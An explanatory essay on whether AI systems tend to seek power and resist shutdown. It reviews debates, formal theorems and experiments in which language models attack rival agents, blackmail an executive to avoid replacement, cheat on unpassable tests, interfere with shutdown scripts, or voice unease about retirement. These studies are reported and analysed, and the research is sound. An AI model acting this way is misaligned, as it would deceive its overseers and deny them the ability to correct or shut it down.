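Suppose a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, and there is some chance *q*, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way. The robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *q* if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, and Russell noted that hatred, a desire for power and a survival instinct play no part in this.

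Zador questioned whether this was the best plan. He argued that killing people is risky in the real world because they retaliate and might build other robots to protect themselves. He was right that Russell's result depends on the robot being able to press the button without penalty. If pressing it carries a penalty of *c*, the robot presses it only when *q* is greater than *c*, so a small risk of interruption no longer justifies an attack. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

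LeCun said that he understood the inference, but that it would matter only if people clever enough to build such machines were foolish enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. He first argued that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a goal with a definite end, and Bostrom also tied self-preservation to goals that extend into the future. But Bostrom had noticed that some goals only seem to have an end. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can always recount them in case it made a mistake, and it may keep gathering resources to do so unless it values something else more. A small penalty for using time and energy would stop the counting, but a designer would have to think of including it.

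LeCun expected designers to put safeguards into the objective from the start and add more when unforeseen behaviour appeared. He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. In the coffee problem, a safeguard amounts to making *c* so large that the robot never presses the button.

But the robot may then lock the door, which has the same effect and carries no penalty. Omohundro had described this problem using the example of a robot that robs people at cash machines. If its designers give it a revulsion to being within 10 feet of a cash machine, it robs people just outside that distance. If they teach it that taking things by force is wrong, it may hire someone else to do it.

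As a safeguard, Omohundro proposed building early systems that place a low value on resources outside a fixed pool and a high value on shutting down when told to, and using them to help design less restricted ones. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines good goals was extremely hard, although simple proposals tended to reproduce the same behaviour in a more complicated form. He and LeCun therefore both wanted to change the objective, and differed mainly over how much care that would take.

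Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, because the usual method in AI assumes the designer knows the right objective and can fix it in advance. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary engineering, in which people notice a bad side effect and correct it. Russell thought it proved his point, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

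They could both be right about Facebook, but the example doesn't settle what a more capable agent would do. Facebook's ranking software didn't understand that its engineers were about to change its objective, whereas the chess robot does understand this and has a reason to prevent it. LeCun argued that machines would be easier to correct than people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, worried that a system much cleverer than its makers might stop them from doing so.

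LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, much as one neural network can evaluate another's output during training. Bengio replied that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that training a network against a fixed one does not work. As a last resort, LeCun proposed a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one. He expected it to win if the two had similar computing power, because he thought specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio took Russell to be worried that an armed defender could also have faulty goals.

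By the end of the exchange, the participants agreed on more than its tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could change. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not, given what was at stake. Russell wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to estimate these risks. Researchers have since tried to prove theorems about how common incentives to seek survival and resources are, and philosophers have questioned what the theorems show.

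LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise animals such as orangutans, which live mostly alone, would try to dominate. An instrumental goal gets its value from the goal it serves, but it can be almost as valuable as that goal. An orangutan that feeds alone may gain very little from ruling other orangutans, so we would expect it to be indifferent to rank even if instrumental goals were strong. A better comparison would hold the final goal fixed and vary how much aggression helps to achieve it.

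### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had done this two years earlier in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They trained small neural networks at DeepMind to play a simple video game called Gathering. Two players move around a field and get 1 point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while, but the shooter gets no points for this. The networks had no evolutionary past and had not been trained on any text about war. They began by acting at random and learned from their scores.

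After 40 million steps of training, networks trained where apples were scarce fired at their rivals often, while those trained where apples were plentiful fired less. The networks also fired more if a hit kept the rival away for longer.

For example, suppose a player can eat at most one apple every 5 steps, and the field produces one apple every 5 steps. Two players who share equally each get one apple every 10 steps. If one removes the other for 50 steps, it collects 10 apples in that time instead of 5. If the field produced two apples every 5 steps, both players would already be eating as fast as they could, so neither would gain by removing the other.

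The extra apples come later, so aggression also depends on how heavily a network weighs future rewards. Each network learned to estimate the future reward from an action, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. With γ at 0.99, the usual setting in the experiment, an apple 50 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its full value. At 0.9 it would count for about 0.005, which would hardly justify shooting a rival to get it. Leibo and colleagues found that networks that discounted the future less were more aggressive, except where apples were very abundant.

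They then matched peaceful and aggressive networks against each other. Where the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both are peaceful but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Players had reason to attack both to exploit a peaceful rival and to protect themselves from an aggressive one. When both fired, they tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples.

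Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and get a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. Leibo and colleagues explained that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Extra capacity helped the networks learn whichever skill was harder and brought more reward. This supports LeCun and Zador's view that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, but it also shows that a system can learn to attack without one.

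Gathering is the kind of example that Omohundro's list of companies and bacteria lacked. But the researchers rewarded each network only for its own apples, so the result doesn't show that selfishness arises by itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, they put in a self-centred goal and the networks learned aggression as a means to it. If they had rewarded both players for the total number of apples, neither would have gained by removing the other to take its share.

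The learned aggression also fits the table imperfectly. Leibo and colleagues compared it to habit rather than deliberation. A network that has learned to shoot during a shortage doesn't reconsider whether shooting still helps, so it could keep shooting after the shortage ends, until further training changed it. In that respect, the learned aggression is more like an inherited drive than the chess robot's calculation is.

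### Language models without food

Later researchers put language models into similar worlds. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed pairs of agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2, and an agent died when its energy ran out. The agents could share energy, or one could kill the other and take its energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but didn't tell the agents to survive.

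GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Judging by the percentages, each model probably had only about six trials per condition, so small differences mean little.

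In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When the path crossed lethal poison, GPT-4o and three other models obeyed in only a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time. An agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had a reason to avoid dying on the way, but refusing to go would not have got it the treasure either.

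The researchers concluded that training on large amounts of text gives models habits of self-preservation. The results fit that explanation for some models, but they vary too much to show that models share an instinct, or that every capable agent reasons its way to the same behaviour. One agent apologised to its neighbour before attacking, explaining that it needed energy to survive. It may have reasoned from its situation, or repeated what a desperate character says in a story.

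## How much do the formal arguments about power-seeking prove?

A robot's owner is about to switch it off for good. If the robot lets her, its only end state is off. If it stays on, it can go to the kitchen, the library or the garden and remain there. We know nothing about what the robot values, so suppose its values for these four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution between 0 and 1. The robot picks the state with the highest value.

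Each state is equally likely to rank highest, so being off is best in one case out of four and staying on is best in three. With *n* rooms, staying on is best in *n* cases out of *n* + 1. Even without fear, the robot usually stays on, because it can reach most of the states it might want only by doing so.

The result changes if the values arise in another way. Suppose the draws are uniform, but training has fixed the value of being off at 0.9. Staying on is then best only if at least one of the three rooms is worth more than 0.9, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Or suppose the robot doesn't care which room it is in, so all the rooms share a single random value. Staying on is then best half the time, however many rooms there are.

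| Assumption | Staying on is best, 3 rooms | Staying on is best, 10 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| All values are independent draws | 75% | 91% |
| Training fixes the value of being off at 0.9 | 27% | 65% |
| The robot doesn't care which room it is in | 50% | 50% |
| Being off is worth nothing | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, extra rooms weaken the effect of the training, because each one is another chance to get a value above 0.9. The last row may be the most realistic for a machine with a job to do. We know without any random draw that Omohundro's chess robot, for example, can't play chess while it is off.

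### Counting reward functions

LeCun and Zador had suggested that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that a version of the robot's tendency follows from the structure of many environments, even without instincts.

Their agent's world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward that depends on the state. Later rewards are discounted by the factor γ, as in Leibo and colleagues' apple game. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows a plan with the highest possible total discounted reward.

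They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many things that it might want:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

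Once the robot is off, it collects the same reward forever. That reward is a single uniform draw, which averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. If the robot is on and about to choose a room, it will get the best of three draws, which averages 3/4.

These figures depend on which rewards we consider likely. If we were certain that the robot valued only being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that holds whatever we believe about the rewards, so they compared all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. For example, a reward function might give 10 for being off and 5, 3 and 0 for the rooms. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four states. Being off gets the 10 in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, in every such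 set of rearrangements, at least as many reward functions favour that action as favour the alternative.

The proof needs a symmetry between the robot's options: swapping the names of some states must turn each future open to it if it doesn't stay on into one open to it if it does. Here we can swap "off" and "kitchen". Staying off for ever becomes staying in the kitchen for ever, which the robot can do if it is on. So for each reward function that favours being off, exchanging the values of those two states gives one that favours staying on. If the robot could be in the kitchen only every other day, it couldn't stay there for ever, and the two futures would no longer match.

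Exact copies are rare in complicated worlds, so Turner and colleagues also proved a result with looser conditions for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If several permanent states are available, such agents tend not to end up in any particular one, whether it is the kitchen or the off state. The robot can pass through the kitchen on its way somewhere else, but it can't come back from being off, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid shutdown altogether.

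Even on this definition, the move that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In one small world in the paper, moving north leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4, and moving north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but north-east is the best move for two-thirds of randomly drawn rewards. The northern position gives access to everything the north-eastern one does, plus one more thing, but going there is a detour for most rewards.

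Turner and colleagues note that real systems rarely find optimal plans or see the whole state of the world. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others, because designers try to choose good rewards. The count of 18 against 6 becomes a probability of 75% only if we have no reason to expect one shuffle more than another.

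### Machines that training can aim

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They used the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If the player values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, it lets the ghost catch it. Swapping death's value with that of either fruit makes the player stay alive to eat that fruit, so for each assignment of these values that leads to death, there are two that lead to a fruit.

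They call a system "retargetable" if its settings can be rearranged in this way. Suppose each setting that leads to a small set of outcomes has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead to a larger set, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. This gives the same *n*-to-1 ratio as the robot with *n* rooms.

The condition covers even a machine that picks an outcome at random, which ends up with a fruit two times out of three without trying to gain power. "Tend to seek power" therefore describes where these systems end up, whether or not they were trying to get there.

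The answer also depends on whether we count goals about moves or goals about outcomes. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can begin by climbing down a ladder, or by going up, left or right, or jumping. If the system's settings attach rewards to first moves, at least four times as many settings favour some other move as favour the ladder. If every move except the ladder were fatal, settings that reward particular moves would still mostly lead the player to its death, but settings that reward later outcomes would mostly lead it down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider goals about moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice. That seems right, since people usually build machines to bring something about. But it means that we have to know which kind of goal a system has before we can count.

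They expect better training methods to make systems more retargetable. DQN, an early game-playing program, never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward can make it collect treasure elsewhere. A program that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the reward is. They argue that today's machines may likewise fail to resist shutdown only because the plan is too complicated for them to carry out.

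But a training method that can aim a system at almost any goal can also aim it at goals under which it accepts being turned off. The count becomes worrying if developers miss their target, and the theorem doesn't measure how often or by how much they will miss. Turner and Tadepalli also point out that a trained system doesn't necessarily want the reward that shaped it. They speculate that different rewards would instil different goals. If so, the count might carry over from rewards to goals, but the proof doesn't cover that step.

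### A robot that counts sheep

Suppose the owner replaces the single off state with nine connected sleep states. The robot can move freely among them but can never leave. There are now twelve end states, and nine of them are sleep states. If we draw their values independently, the robot goes to sleep 75% of the time, whereas it chose the single off state only 25% of the time.

The philosopher David Thorstad calls this kind of place Dreamland. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that it presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, there is an easy way to keep machines harmless. If they reply that a clever agent would see that the sleeping states are all much alike, they give up the method of counting states that they used to conclude that agents avoid shutdown.

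A defender could answer that the sleeping states are alike, whereas the world outside contains very different things for an agent to care about. That is plausible, and it explains why nobody should expect Dreamland to work as a safety measure. But this answer relies on a claim about what agents care about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one. The robot that didn't care which room it was in also showed that the argument needs such a claim, since giving it a thousand more rooms would still leave the odds of its staying on at one-half.

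Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those four values, 18 would make a crime his favourite option. The numbers are the same for the robot and its off switch. But it isn't just luck that he prefers to help her, and thinking of more crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his genes and upbringing rather than a random shuffle.

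He is right that a count isn't a probability. But the example is less reassuring about machines, because we know from long experience that most children don't grow up to rob old ladies, and we have no such experience with superintelligent machines. Thorstad argues that such a machine would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but a machine could learn that people consider shutdown better without preferring it itself, as with Yudkowsky's young AI and retaliation.

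### What an indifferent agent takes

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an older model that does not involve counting goals. The model divides the world into regions. The agent scores each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total. Its actions in one region may produce resources that it can use in another.

In their simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0000. People live in a second region, which they have arranged as 1001, and the agent is indifferent to that region. If it leaves the people's bits alone, it can burn two of its own and use the energy to flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of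 the people's bits, it can flip all four of its own and score 4.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved this in general. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, can take resources from it without a net loss, and can use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then all of its best plans involve taking them. A little concern for the region doesn't change this. In the example, taking the people's bits raises the agent's score from 2 points to 4. If the agent also got 1 point when the region was exactly as the people had left it, it would still burn the bits, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If it got 3 points for this, it would leave the bits alone.

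Caring about the people's region in the wrong way wouldn't protect their arrangement either. An agent that likes 1s in *every* region would never leave that arrangement at 1001, because it could always burn one 0 and use the energy to flip the other to a 1.

Other writers had argued that an intelligent machine would trade with people, or would ignore them because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. In this model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking would. Resources elsewhere protect people only if collecting people's own resources would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that collecting them would be such a poor return on Earth, where a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

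Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone Omohundro has already convinced. The agent in their model knows the result of every plan, which no real machine does. It also stands outside the world it acts on, so self-preservation is awkward to represent. The model's main contribution is to state exactly when an agent would take resources. It doesn't estimate how likely a real machine is to be indifferent to people, or to care about them too little.

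### Can we say which option gives more power?

These theorems make specific assumptions about the agent's goals or its world. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result. He was responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who had argued that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power isn't.

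According to Thorstad, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to favour choices that keep their options open. But Gallow argued that disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible, just as a person may like having a second job offer without being willing to sabotage the other candidates.

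Gallow also complained that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney's definition doesn't mention the agent's ends and is based instead on the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives each final outcome some probability. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

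Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their values are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any range of values, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger set of lotteries than the one with the smaller set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can make whatever it wants a little more likely, the agent is practically certain to choose the position with the larger set and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

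He applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, but a surviving one could also choose to do nothing, so survival seems to offer every lottery that destruction does and usually more. Tarsney calls this an idealisation, and it can fail. Suppose the owner will give the robot's motor to a hospital once the robot is off for good. The robot can't bring that about by staying on and sitting still. Survival then adds some possibilities but removes this one, so it no longer offers every lottery that destruction does.

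Most real choices are like this, with each option closing off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no single score can rank every position by power so that random agents always tend to choose the higher-ranked one. With four outcomes, his proof uses a choice between two abilities. A veto lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

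| The agent's values | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the boost. Shuffling the values within the first or second row never changes which ability the agent wants. We have to know something about what an agent is like to predict which ability it will seek.

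The prediction becomes stronger for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes both the veto and the boost, and no other position is better, whatever the agent values. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

Even so, an agent may decide not to try to take power. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and its present prospects are worth *u*. It should try only if its chance of success is greater than *u*. If its prospects are worth 0.3, a one-in-three chance is enough. If they are worth 0.95, it should try only if it is nearly sure to succeed. Tarsney thinks we may learn rather little from the thesis in a world with many strong rivals, where attempts at power are dangerous and nobody gets close to absolute control. Powerful rivals, which strengthened the case for an artificial temper,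 make it harder to predict that a machine will seek power.

One agent's power also need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't stop her. Tarsney leaves open how often power is a contest of this kind, though the answer matters a great deal to whether a power-seeking machine would take power from people.

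### Would a machine rob the bank?

Thorstad's main complaint is that writers move between three claims without distinguishing them. Bostrom's thesis contains the first two, that some things, such as money, help with many different goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. An argument for catastrophe also needs the third, that agents will pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, and few people would want to rule the world.

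The example shows that an agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one of them when doing so would harm the others. This holds for any such agent, human or not.

The analogy is weaker as evidence about what machines would do. Thorstad supposes that he could get away with robbing a bank, which removes the ordinary practical reason not to do it. He still wouldn't, because he values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Those scruples come from human evolution and upbringing. A machine that lacked our anger and ambition because nobody had put them in might lack our scruples for the same reason. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has no such scruples and robs people at cash machines.

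Thorstad adds that an agent would have to be "utterly unconcerned" with the consequences to sacrifice humanity for power. The bit example shows that it wouldn't. The agent that gave 1 point for leaving the people's region intact did care about it, but burned it for a gain of 2. An agent that maximises a total weighs its scruples against other gains, and a large enough gain will outweigh them. Many people treat their scruples more like rules, and wouldn't rob the bank for ten times the money. Elsewhere in the paper, Thorstad allows that an agent could value some goal so strongly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people, but he wants an argument that developers will build such agents.

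The usual argument is that training can go wrong in ways nobody notices. In one example, a program rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. In another, a program trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand much more about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

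That is some evidence that a language model won't interpret an instruction as narrowly as the tomato program did. But an answer to a question about tumours is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had something to gain. In Masumori and Ikegami's world without food, the same model attacked its neighbour in most trials.

Tarsney would set a lower standard of proof than Thorstad. He says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that the chance is 50%. His results concern agents with random values, and he gives no argument that real machines will have them. He also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent, he suggests, it is no more likely to have this dislike than an intrinsic liking for seeking power, so the overall tendency towards power could remain.

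All of these results therefore apply best to a mind whose values we can't predict at all, such as one from a distant part of Yudkowsky's map of possible minds. They apply less well to a machine that has learned from human writing, because the shuffles of its values aren't equally likely. Most human authors think it's wrong to rob old ladies, which makes some of the shuffles less likely. Most also want to stay alive, which could make the machine resist shutdown more often than the count suggests.

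## Do systems trained on human writing inherit human drives?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a language model continuing a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job that he secretly wants. To predict the next sentence well, the language model has to account for how a man with David's ambition would treat a rival. In the language model's continuation, David writes Linda a lukewarm reference.

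In 2001, Yudkowsky mentioned only in a footnote that an AI could acquire human motives through imitation. But people often write about anger, fear and ambition, so a system that predicts their writing has to model these motives, even if no programmer chose to include them.

A system could still portray a motive without having it, as a novelist does. David's ambition would affect what a machine does only if the machine acted as someone like David.

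### How an author becomes an assistant

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think AI assistants do act as characters. In the first stage of training, a model learns to portray a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce the replies they like. On this account, the later training shapes the Assistant's character, and users mostly deal with that character. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model, and credit earlier writers with the idea.

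It would explain an odd result from 2025. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write computer code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code. If training selects a character, each piece of bad code is evidence about who the Assistant is. Here is how that could work, with invented numbers:

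| Kind of assistant | Probability before | Chance of adding an unrequested hole | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and helpful | 90% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 60% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 34% |

Each number in the last column is the product of the first two numbers in its row, divided by the sum of those products for all three rows. For the malicious assistant, this gives 0.005/0.0149, so one example of bad code has raised the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%.

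When researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code if asked, so doing so would be weak evidence about its character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version of their account, in which training only updates probabilities like those in the table, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Some small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during later training, so this training can add abilities as well as select among characters.

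### Borrowed bodies and borrowed plots

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers had no reason to reward such claims. The models seem to have given the Assistant character a body because most characters in the training text have one.

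Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Panic that hurts play is hard to explain as a way to win. It looks more like a habit the model picked up from human writing.

Models can also draw motives from fictional machines. Marks and colleagues wrote the first few words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which were about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI disasters. Claude's later training very probably didn't reward this goal. But the researchers had told the model that it had a secret goal, so the result shows only that it drew on such writing for a villain's motive, not that it already had one.

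Yudkowsky expected that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would act without a grievance. Marks and colleagues think a grievance is possible. If a model portrays the Assistant as human-like and mistreated by people, it might go on to portray resentment and then revenge. This is a prediction from their theory, but it contradicts the idea that resentful machines belong only in films. Training the Assistant to deny having feelings could increase the risk, because the model might conclude that the Assistant has feelings and is hiding them. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

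### Is there anything behind the character?

If the Assistant is a character, something else is portraying it. Some people imagine this as an alien creature wearing a friendly mask, which it could take off to pursue its own goals. Others compare the model to a computer running a simulation, with no aims of its own. On the second view, understanding the character's motives would be enough to predict what the system does.

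One experiment suggests that the character's preferences can affect what the model writes even when it isn't writing as that character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a *user's* message about a coin flip. The Assistant would solve a dice problem if the coin landed heads and write a program for harming a city's population if it landed tails. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked better, whereas the same model before its later training gave roughly even odds.

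AlphaZero learned to pursue wins without any human text, so training can also produce goal-seeking that doesn't come from a character. Marks and colleagues accept this and expect that much more post-training could allow such goals to develop in language models. However, they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

### Turning desperation up and down

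A model might talk of panic or frustration without anything inside it connecting that talk to its behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a connection in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories in which a character felt that emotion. A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the stories about each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. After some cleaning, this gave them a pattern for each emotion, such as desperation or calm. They could measure how strongly each pattern was present, and strengthen or weaken it while the model worked.

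The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, the patterns changed as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous, though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

These emotion patterns also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had it compare 64 activities in pairs and scored them with the rating system used in chess. Strengthening the pattern for bliss while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. If the model had chosen the activity over some rival half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time. Strengthening the pattern for hostility lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce that 50% to about 15%.

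In one scenario, the model manages email at a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The model normally blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. The researchers also measured how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks where no honest solution could pass all the tests.

| Pattern | Blackmail when stronger | Blackmail when weaker | Cheating when stronger | Cheating when weaker |
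|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperation | 72% | 0% | about 70% | about 5% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% | about 10% | about 65% |

The changes behind the cheating figures were twice as large as those behind the blackmail figures. When the researchers strengthened desperation, the model could cheat without writing anything that sounded desperate, so its tone is not a reliable warning of cheating.

A little extra anger made blackmail more common, but a lot of it led the model to tell the whole company about the affair. A calculating blackmailer would have kept the secret, because the threat is worthless once everyone knows. The model behaved more like an enraged person than like Omohundro's chess robot, and its anger resembled an inherited drive, which can persist when it no longer helps.

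However, Sofroniew and colleagues had produced this rage by artificially strengthening the corresponding pattern inside the model. They also found no lasting mood, as the patterns rise and fall with the passage being processed, and they do not claim that the model feels anything. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from a Stanford laboratory, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

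Later training also changes the patterns. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 gloomier, more reflective, less playful and less spiteful. When a user asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the model before this training said it would accept the decision, while the finished model said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". So we can't assume that a fear of death comes from human text and that later training removes it. The calmer answer may itself be an imitation, since it reads like the standard reply of earlier chatbots.

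### Three explanations for resisting shutdown

Blackmailing Kyle could be imitation, with the model writing what a threatened character would do. It could also be instrumental reasoning, like the chess robot's. Or the model might be confused about what people want from it, for instance because it takes the scenario for a puzzle that it has to solve. These explanations predict different things:

| If the cause is | The behaviour should fall when researchers |
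|---|---|
| Imitation | change the character or the story but not the stakes |
| Instrumental reasoning | make survival useless for the goal |
| Confusion | make the instructions clearer |

No single test completely separates imitation from instrumental reasoning, because a model could imitate a character who reasons instrumentally. Its training text includes many years of writing about robots that reason this way.

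### Clearer instructions

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems to solve and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The Claude and Gemini models almost always let the shutdown happen.

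One sentence removed most of o3's resistance, which suggests that much of it came from confusion. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued for this explanation in 2025 after reanalysing the test. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers said explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

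Palisade then tested more models with its own, clearer instructions. Chin reports that resistance fell but didn't vanish, and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, still interfered about 90% of the time. Confusion over priorities can't easily explain that.

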